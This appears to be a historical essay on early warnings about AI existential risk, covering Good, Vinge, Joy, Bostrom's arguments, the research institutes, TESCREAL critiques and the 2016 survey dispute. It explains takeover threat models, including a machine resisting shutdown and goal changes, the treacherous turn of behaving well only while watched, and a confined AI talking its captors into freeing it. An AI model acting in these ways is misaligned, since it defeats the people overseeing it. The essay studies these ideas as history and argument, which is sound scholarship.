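# Early public warnings about AI existential risk and their relation to effective altruism

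## Warnings about machine takeover, and the groups that studied it, before 2014

In 2014 and 2015, several of the best-known people in science and technology publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. They included Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; the physicist Stephen Hawking; Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates; and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the same years, effective altruism, a young movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good, was adopting preventing human extinction as one of its causes. Musk and the others may have taken their worry from the movement, reached it independently, or drawn on earlier thinkers whom its members had also read.

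The fear that machines might displace people is about 150 years older than effective altruism. Mathematicians, novelists and engineers had worked out most of the argument behind the warnings of 2014 before the movement was named.

### Existential risk and superintelligence

In *Existential Risks*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the phrase "existential risk" its usual definition: a risk that, if it came about, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore also covers a world in which people live on forever under a repressive global regime. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global, but humanity could eventually recover from it. An existential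 risk threatens harm that is both global and permanent.

In 2002, Bostrom compiled a long list of dangers. He ranked those that might end intelligent life suddenly in rough order of likelihood, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The first three dangers were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules), nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that nobody should put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but that figure covers everything on the list, not just AI. He added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. Bostrom and, later, effective altruists developed that remark into an argument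 about the enormous number of people who could live in future.

### Why a more intelligent machine might escape control

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the first step of the argument that machines could take over. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often quote the passage, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

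Good's argument assumes, without proof, that each round of improvement makes the next one possible. Vinge wrote that if engineers never managed to automate the hard work of design, computing power would level off and runaway improvement would never start.

Good thought the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some who repeat the passage leave out that condition, as Gizmodo did by cutting the sentence short. Good was also sometimes hopeful. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Six years later, Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human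 survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. An agent could use that skill to cure disease, count the grains of sand on a beach, or calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom thought a goal like calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values, because it is so simple.

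Bostrom answered the objection that such a powerful mind would see that harming people is wrong. He argued that even if there are moral truths, and even if fully understanding them would move anyone to act on them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This is a claim about what is possible, and does not establish that engineers will build such a machine. The legal philosopher John Danaher similarly observed in *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom's defence assumes a programmer could give an AI stable final goals that override everything else, and that it depends heavily on the words "could be".

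The last step of the argument is that a machine with an odd but harmless-sounding goal might still be dangerous. Suppose a machine can plan well and its only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would calculate fewer digits if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, more energy and better technology, because these would let it calculate more digits. None of this requires a survival instinct or hostility. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims are useful whatever the final goal. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Humans would be an obstacle because they might interfere, and they are also made of matter the machine could use.

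Even a machine with a modest goal may keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom considered a machine told to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again, and it could continue indefinitely if it had no other use for those resources.

Bostrom took the idea from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had published it in 2008, and added some limits. Expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that faces rivals of equal power. Even if we know that a machine has reason to acquire resources, we can predict little about how it would do so. How much the idea of convergence can support is still disputed, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to test whether it makes catastrophe likely. Every step of the argument is a prediction about machines, so people can find it convincing without holding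 any view about charity or the value of future generations.

### From Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

People had long been making parts of this case. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a small AI research group, compiled a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he published under the pen name lukeprog (2012). The timeline begins in 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and called for their destruction. In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

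By 1970 Good had seen why switching off a machine might fail. A clever enough machine could recommend its own operators, ensure that they were well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", and he proposed an association to study the subject, but no such body existed for another thirty years.

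Muehlhauser said that one reason to collect this history was to learn "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk". The timeline suggests that they do so fairly often, though the later entries are less independent than they look. Vinge had read Good, as well as the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Bill Joy mentioned both Moravec and Drexler in his own warning seven years later.

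Vinge presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening, and asked readers to think of how people treat animals.

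Much of the paper argues that nobody could stop this. Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using only what they produced. Vinge thought confinement would fail, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the freer version. Laws against the technology, he believed, would merely ensure that someone else built it first.

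Joy's warning is the closest precedent for those of 2014. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) for a general readership in the magazine *Wired*. He traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book on the merging of humans and machines. One passage described people drifting into such dependence on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy found the reasoning hard to dismiss, then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He next turned to Moravec's prediction that robots would succeed humans, and then reread Drexler. Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more.

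Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. His reasons for concern only partly match Bostrom's. He was most alarmed that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves out of control, and he wrote little in the essay about a machine with the wrong goal. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up certain lines of research as the United States had given up biological weapons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied within months that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Hawking's first warning about intelligent computers followed in 2001. A prominent technologist had therefore reached a mass audience with a warning of extinction, and started a public dispute over it, years before anyone organised effective altruism.

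### The organisations

The people who worked on the subject professionally came largely out of transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. A transhumanist mailing list, the extropians list, opened in 1991. According to lukeprog, its members tried out many ideas that Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a similar background. In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom described it as an expanded version of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings. Drexler had started the institute in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom was then at Yale, and Oxford had no institute for such questions.

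Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky then grew worried about what a superintelligence might do, and by 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and turned to studying the danger.

That same year Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a technology writer who gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Only a small part of it went to Bostrom, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of him. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg (2024), is an insider's history that he admits is neither complete nor unbiased. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement.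 AI became a main research topic only after 2010.

| Organisation | Founded | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | 2000 | At first to hasten AI, later to study its dangers |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Academic research on humanity's long-run prospects |
| GiveWell | 2007 | Finding the charities that achieve most per dollar |
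| Giving What We Can | 2009 | A pledge to give at least 10 per cent of income |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | Advice on careers that do the most good |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | 2011–12 | Parent body for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Academic research on threats to human survival |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Reducing extreme risks from powerful technology |

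The two oldest groups that studied machine takeover did not grow out of effective altruism or take their central idea from it, because they predate the movement, which took shape between about 2009 and 2012. GiveWell is also older than the movement's name, but its founders were comparing charities, and they became part of the movement as it formed.

After 2009 the groups are harder to separate, especially in Oxford. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, was also on the research staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked closely with it. The institute's ties to Yudkowsky's circle were older. In November 2006 it helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong, the forum of what people now call the rationalist community, grew out of that blog. Yudkowsky also spoke at the institute's 2008 conference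 on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom thanked both Ord and Muehlhauser for comments on the 2012 paper about machine goals. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

So a public figure who learned about the danger from Bostrom in 2014 learned about it from someone who had written on it for more than a decade and whose office neighbours were effective altruists. Much of the dispute is over whether that counts as learning about it from the movement.

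### *Superintelligence*, and the movement in 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which brought the argument to a wide public, began in 2009 as a book about existential risk in general. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI grew much larger than planned. An early manuscript circulated at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, whose AI company DeepMind was new at the time. The book came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller.

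Bostrom begins with ways superintelligence might arise, including AI software, copying a human brain into a computer, and biologically improving people. He doesn't say when it will arise. He argues that the change from roughly human ability to something far beyond it could be quick, and that if it is, the leading project may gain an advantage that no rival or government can overcome. The book then follows the reasoning of the 2012 paper. In an essay published by the IEET, Danaher summarizes the part on convergence as a set of "good tricks" that suit almost any goal. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, by which he means that it will happen unless people take effective steps to prevent it.

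Testing the machine first may not be enough. A system that is still weak has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because its makers would shut it down if it misbehaved. Good conduct in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of what the system would do once nobody could stop it, a problem Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The remaining chapters discuss prevention, either by limiting what the machine can do or by trying to give it safe goals. Bostrom expects limits to work only for a while, and regards the choice of goals as the real problem, which people must solve before the machine exists. Nobody knew how to write down human values in a form a machine would follow as intended.

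In 2014 effective altruism had a few thousand active supporters at most, many of them students and recent graduates, with centres in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its best-known thinkers, Ord and William MacAskill, were young philosophers at Oxford. Its supporters shared a habit of asking how much good a sum of money or a career would do compared with the alternatives, more than they shared a doctrine. A newcomer would probably have heard first about malaria nets, since GiveWell recommended a charity that distributed them, or about the pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. Other supporters worked on the suffering of farm animals. Those who worried about extinction were often also readers of LessWrong, and some had been worrying about it since before the movement began.

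## Three answers to where the warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from

People who say that effective altruism was behind the warnings may mean that the organised movement brought the worry to Musk, Hawking and the others through its charities, donors, conferences or spokespeople. Or they may mean only that the worry came from a writer or a book that effective altruists also relied on. It is easy to confuse this weaker claim with the stronger one, usually because of Bostrom's connection to both. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the host said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ended up having a big influence on Musk. Whether that would make the movement responsible for Musk's worry depends on how far Bostrom counts as part of it.

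Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's best-known critics, considers Bostrom very close to the movement. At an online Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres cited the office that Bostrom's institute shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. That closeness does not show who gave ideas to whom, and in this case Bostrom had the idea before the movement did.

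A warning may be derived, meaning the speaker took it from the effective altruism movement; independent, meaning the speaker reached it without the movement; or from a common source, meaning the speaker and the movement both drew on earlier work. The origin may differ between speakers. Hawking's 2001 warning cannot derive from a movement that took shape around 2009, but it is harder to tell for someone who first spoke up in 2015.

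### Derived from the movement

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published the best-known argument for a link in 2024. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the libertarian transhumanism of the 1990s. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists look forward to a human future in space. Longtermism, a term from about 2017, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

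Gebru and Torres argue that these seven sets of beliefs share so many people and ideas that they amount to one movement. Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because introducing Bostrom properly meant connecting him to several of the ideologies, and doing the same for everyone else named in the paper was "unmanageable".

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because its supporters want to go beyond the human species altogether. Torres says AI matters so much to them because they could have a superintelligent machine re-engineer humanity. This belief supports both hope and dread, since a machine powerful enough to create a paradise could also kill everyone if it went wrong. *Whose Safety?* (2026),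 a paper on race and AI safety that builds on the thesis, reports that Gebru and Torres see here the pairing of utopia and apocalypse found in Christianity and other religions.

If they are right, a businessman who warns about superintelligence while funding its construction is being consistent, because both actions follow from the same beliefs about how much it could do. This is a strength of the account, since some of the people who gave the warnings also backed AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists Musk and Altman among the bundle's adherents or sympathisers. DAIR adds the political charge that people building AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability for the harm their systems already do.

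The thesis is much less useful for dating a particular warning. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies are racing to build human-level AI, and the warnings of 2014 are a side issue for them. Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s and its enormous influence in Silicon Valley to "since about 2015". Musk and Hawking had already spoken by then. Effective altruism is also only one of the movement's seven parts, and it came later than transhumanism and its 1990s offshoots, which had the most to do with superintelligence. So the thesis could be entirely right about Musk's outlook even if he took nothing from effective altruism.

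Writers also disagree about whether the seven belong together. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes them as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, and asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". If it covers nearly everyone in Silicon Valley who has thought about the far future, the fact that Musk fits it is weak evidence of whom he had been reading.

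Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) approach the question by studying how the AI safety community produces knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. The researchers examined four places where the community does its work: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They ask the reader to imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career by asking how to do the most good, and ends up building language models at a technology company. The student comes to share the worry about AI through friends, reading and work, without anyone asking them to accept a doctrine.

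Ahmed and colleagues conclude that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field of AI safety. Their account of how people enter the field is persuasive, but it fits an undergraduate in 2020 much better than it fits Stephen Hawking. They also describe "overlapping communities" that merged over time, which implies they were once more separate. They say the ideas reached the mainstream around 2022. That year, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into effective altruist causes, shortly before his exchange went bankrupt.

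Since 2023 a cruder version of the derived answer has circulated in American politics. Opponents of regulation, who share little else with Gebru and Torres, argue that alarm about AI is the product of a well-funded movement and would hardly exist without the money. The money is real. DAIR directs readers to a Politico report about a cryptocurrency tycoon's gift, which the report treats as a sign of "the rising financial power of AI-focused organizations". The political theorists Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, put investment in AI safety since 2015 at more than $300 million, citing Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of it. But grants made after 2015 cannot have caused a warning given in 2014. They may well explain why the worry lasted afterwards, why people came to work on it professionally, and why legislators heard about it.

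### Independent of the movement

The public figures mostly presented the worry as their own judgement of where the technology was heading. This is plausible, because people had been arriving at versions of the argument since Butler's day, and a famous physicist or a software billionaire could have done so too. But people are often wrong about where their ideas came from, and a speaker has little reason to list sources in a television interview.

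The sociologist Vassilis Galanos offered an explanation that does not involve effective altruism. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos observes that the revival of AI after 2010 brought a run of public warnings from "prestigious intellectuals, scientists, and entrepreneurs" who had made their names in other fields. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people with undoubted authority in one subject who are also treated as authorities when they speak about another, whether or not they know it well.

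Galanos constructs a chronology and interprets it using sociological work on expertise. It draws on the commentators' statements in the press between 2014 and 2018, and on government policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos traces the interplay between the statements, then looks for their effect on the policy documents. Galanos finds that this sequence of events systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and influenced policy, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommends that governments include them.

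World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a short article from the end of that year, is an example of this press coverage. It opens by observing that comments from Musk and Hawking, along with Bostrom's new book, had "the media buzzing" about an existential threat. The three appear in a single sentence, as if they were parts of one event. A reader who had missed all of them would have thought that several eminent people had reached the same conclusion, but could not have told whether they had done so separately.

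*The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a later talk by Galanos, suggests why the specialists may have left so much room for outsiders such as Hawking and Musk. Researchers in symbolic AI, who try to write intelligence down as explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises had led to collapses in funding, and they often criticised talk of existential risk. Researchers on neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, had for a time avoided the name "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations. Hawking and Musk, who according to Galanos had little or no knowledge of AI programming, had no such history to make them careful.

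Many critics at the time also attacked the speakers' competence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes some of their titles in its reference list. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that Hawking was afraid of AI "without having a clue what AI is". Another writer wanted to change the conversation "before Elon Musk dooms us all", and a news story reported that Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, thought Musk "exactly wrong". These titles present the speakers as individuals who should have known better. One critic on the list, Özkural, did target a group, the transhumanists, in a piece on "scams and frauds".

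Some AI experts also gave early warnings. Stuart Russell, an AI expert and professor of computer science at Berkeley, signed the article that brought Hawking's view to wide attention in April 2014. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek as the article's other authors. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander listed AI researchers who shared the concern. He included only full professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies, and only if they had made several strong statements on the subject. He was responding to a list by the writer Ramez Naam, and argued that leading researchers had helped raise the issue "from the very beginning".

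In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) shared Alexander's list with readers of the Future of Life Institute's website and complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. Neither writer was neutral, since Alexander was a leading figure in the rationalist community and the institute existed partly to promote the concern. The list also includes only people who agreed, so it cannot be used to judge how many disagreed. Still, it does show that some specialists held the view and that newspapers preferred to quote celebrities. Newspaper coverage may therefore partly explain the absence of specialists that Galanos found.

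Galanos's study explains how the warnings spread and why people listened, but it does not establish where each speaker first met the idea. Galanos recommends further research into the networks between the prestigious individuals and the origins of the new institutes for studying risk. If the speakers were as ignorant of AI as charged, they are less likely to have reached the idea independently. A researcher who has built learning systems might come to fear them from experience, but a cosmologist who has never built one presumably got the argument from a book, a colleague or a conversation.

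### Older sources that both sides used

Historians of transhumanism trace the warnings back several decades. Bell and Taillandier begin with British scientists after the First World War. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal hoped that science would remake the human body and carry humanity into space, and they expected socialism to come with it. After the Second World War, the centre of this thinking moved to the United States and its politics became liberal or libertarian. Transhumanists there looked to computers as well as biology to improve human beings.

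The line then runs through the extropians. In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, two students in California, started the magazine *Extropy*, and an institute and a mailing list followed. Bostrom, who was part of that circle, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for people who did not share the extropians' hostility to government. He later argued that states should act together against existential risks, because people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, and nobody can learn from an accident that destroys the species. He also argued that markets would not solve the problem, because nobody profits today from survival in the distant future.

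Effective altruists appear only at the end of this history. Bell and Taillandier write that philosophers and investors who favoured evidence-based philanthropy "have drawn on Bostrom's work" to argue for spending on existential risk. They also describe a separate connection between transhumanism and the technology industry. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel have promoted human augmentation and the settlement of space, and building a machine with general intelligence is an old transhumanist ambition. An entrepreneur in Silicon Valley could therefore have picked up the idea of superintelligence there, independently of a philosopher in Oxford who picked it up from Bostrom.

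Taillandier's earlier work supports part of this. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) studies mostly American writing from the 1960s onwards and finds artificial superintelligence there alongside cronyics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and nanotechnology. Her *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* shows that transhumanist visions of the future ranged from utopias to warnings of catastrophe, so someone reading this literature for its promises would have met the warnings too. But Taillandier also found that its writers disagreed about what would bring about the new age. Some relied on the freedom of individuals to remake themselves, some on the market, and some on rationally adding up everybody's interests over the long term. These disagreements make it hard to treat transhumanism as a single set of beliefs that a billionaire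 could have taken whole from Bostrom.

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at Antwerp, makes a far more aggressive argument from similar history. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists realised around 2000 that their libertarian politics and boundless optimism were putting people off. James Hughes, one of their organisers, advised them in 2002 to stress safety, fairness and a role for government. They then presented their aims as humanitarian, at first by promising that new technology would save lives, and later by promising to protect humanity from the same technology. Gleiberman compares the second approach to inoculation, because a movement that admits the dangers of its project early is harder to attack for them. Effective altruism, she argues, then made the project respectable by putting charity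 such as malaria nets first in its public image.

Her most interesting evidence is two appeals that the Singularity Institute published in 2002, when it still hoped to hasten superintelligence. "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" the institute asked, and answered no. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, made similar calculations in 2006, comparing the years of healthy life gained by ending ageing with those gained by feeding the hungry. So some transhumanists were already judging causes by the good done per dollar several years before Giving What We Can existed.

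This is good evidence that the ideas are older than the movement, but weaker evidence of a plan. Two groups may have similar aims because one is a disguise for the other, or because some people belonged to both and brought their interests with them. Gleiberman herself allows that effective altruists hold diverse views. If her history is right, it is also harder to attribute the warnings of 2014 to effective altruism in particular, since every important part of the message was available from transhumanists ten years earlier.

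Not all the older sources were transhumanist. In their history of the study of existential risk, S. J. Beard and Torres go back to fiction about the end of humanity, including Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* and the work of H. G. Wells, and to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan has written about how people came to think of human extinction as possible at all. Torres thus appears under two of the three answers, which overlap because most of the TESCREAL bundle consists of older sources. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) adds that Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and other novelists supplied several generations of engineers with ideas. Physicists and programmers who read science fiction as teenagers could have learned about the rebellious computer there rather than from Bostrom.

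Computer science had its own tradition of warning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". His worry came from his work in cybernetics, the field he founded to study control and feedback in machines and animals. Someone who took the idea from Wiener, Turing or Good would share a source with effective altruists without drawing on transhumanism.

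The abundance of older sources also weakens this answer. A century and a half of novels, essays and lectures contains a precedent for almost any statement about dangerous machines, so resemblance alone does not show where a warning came from. There also has to be some sign that the speaker had read the earlier work or knew the people who wrote it.

### Etzioni's complaint against Bostrom's book

In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* that blamed the alarm on *Superintelligence*. He thought Bostrom had relied too much on surveys of AI researchers' opinions, so he conducted one of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, in March 2016 the main American association for AI research sent a one-question anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant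 records in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that standard, 92.5 per cent of respondents agreed with him, and he concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

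Russell was one of the 80 respondents. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Bostrom thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same figures would have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligent AI inevitable. They asked whether Etzioni would also dismiss the worst effects of climate change because they were decades away.

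According to Dafoe and Russell, Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than Etzioni's on the point in dispute, but it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an existential catastrophe was. The 15 per cent combines both answers, so a researcher who expected mass unemployment but no catastrophe could have reached it through "on balance bad" alone.

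The two sides disagreed less about where the alarm came from than their tone suggests. Dafoe and Russell accepted that *Superintelligence* had had a large effect. They attributed this to its explanation of how a superintelligent machine could do great harm and why the work of preventing that harm should start early, and they denied that the case depended on predicting when the machine would arrive. They then named Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as people who had pointed to the risk earlier. In their view, Bostrom had clearly stated an old worry from within computer science. They never mention effective altruism in their reply.

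Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016, in an argument over a book, a survey and some newspaper stories. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details.

### Four tests

The evidence about each speaker consists of when they first voiced the worry, what sources they named, whom they had met or funded, and what reasons they gave. The three answers lead to different expectations about each of these.

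| Test | If derived | If independent | If from a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The worry appears only after the movement has taken up AI and the speaker has met its ideas | The worry may appear at any time, including before 2009 | The worry follows the speaker's contact with older work, before or after 2009 |
| Stated sources | Effective altruist groups, writers or arguments | The speaker's own work or observation of the technology | Good, Vinge, Bostrom, other AI theorists, or science fiction |
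| Money and contacts | Meetings with the movement, or gifts to it or from it, come before the warning | No such links, or links that begin only after the warning | Links to older circles come first, and links to the movement come later if at all |
| Reasons given | The number of people who could live in future, and a comparison with other good causes | Fears stated in the speaker's own terms, perhaps mixed with worries about jobs or war | An intelligence explosion, or a machine with the wrong goal |

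Dates can rule out effective altruism as the source of a warning from 2001, but they can't establish it as the source of one from 2015. The order of events in 2014 and 2015 also allows for influence in both directions. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* places the warning by Hawking and his co-authors in April 2014, the start of the Future of Life Institute in May, and the institute's open letter on AI research and Musk's $10 million gift to it later. Because Musk gave the money after issuing his own warnings, the gift is better evidence of what his worry led him to do than of whether the movement had prompted it.

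A speaker's own account of their sources is more direct evidence, provided the speaker was candid and remembered correctly. A warning is harder to classify when the speaker named Bostrom. It fits a common source if his work from before the movement counts as the origin, but it is closer to derivation if the speaker came to his book through effective altruists. Deciding between the two requires finding out which of the speaker's contacts recommended the book, and when.

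The reasons a speaker gave look like the most promising test of where a warning came from, because the astronomical-stakes argument is more distinctive than the fear of losing control of a machine, which everyone shares. The argument holds that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs most other good works. A speaker who used it in 2014 would have sounded very like an effective altruist. But Bostrom had published the argument in 2003, and in 2002 the Singularity Institute was already asking donors where their money would do the most good. Giving these reasons would therefore show that a speaker thought much as the movement did, but showing that the movement had supplied them would still take dates or contacts.

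## Effective altruism's argument for putting extinction risk first

The astronomical-stakes argument goes back to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of the smaller war and their descendants could still live out the rest of that history.

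Effective altruists needed more than this comparison to conclude that they should work on AI before malaria. Their full case has six premises:

1. People who will live in the future count for as much as people alive now.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now.
3. If humanity dies out, none of them will ever live.
4. People can lower the probability of that happening.
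5. When outcomes are uncertain, one should do whatever has the highest expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed.
6. Advanced AI is among the largest risks of extinction, and among the most neglected.

Without the premise about AI, the argument would support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons just as well. Whether the public warnings relied on the other premises is a separate question.

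### How many people might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling those stars. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

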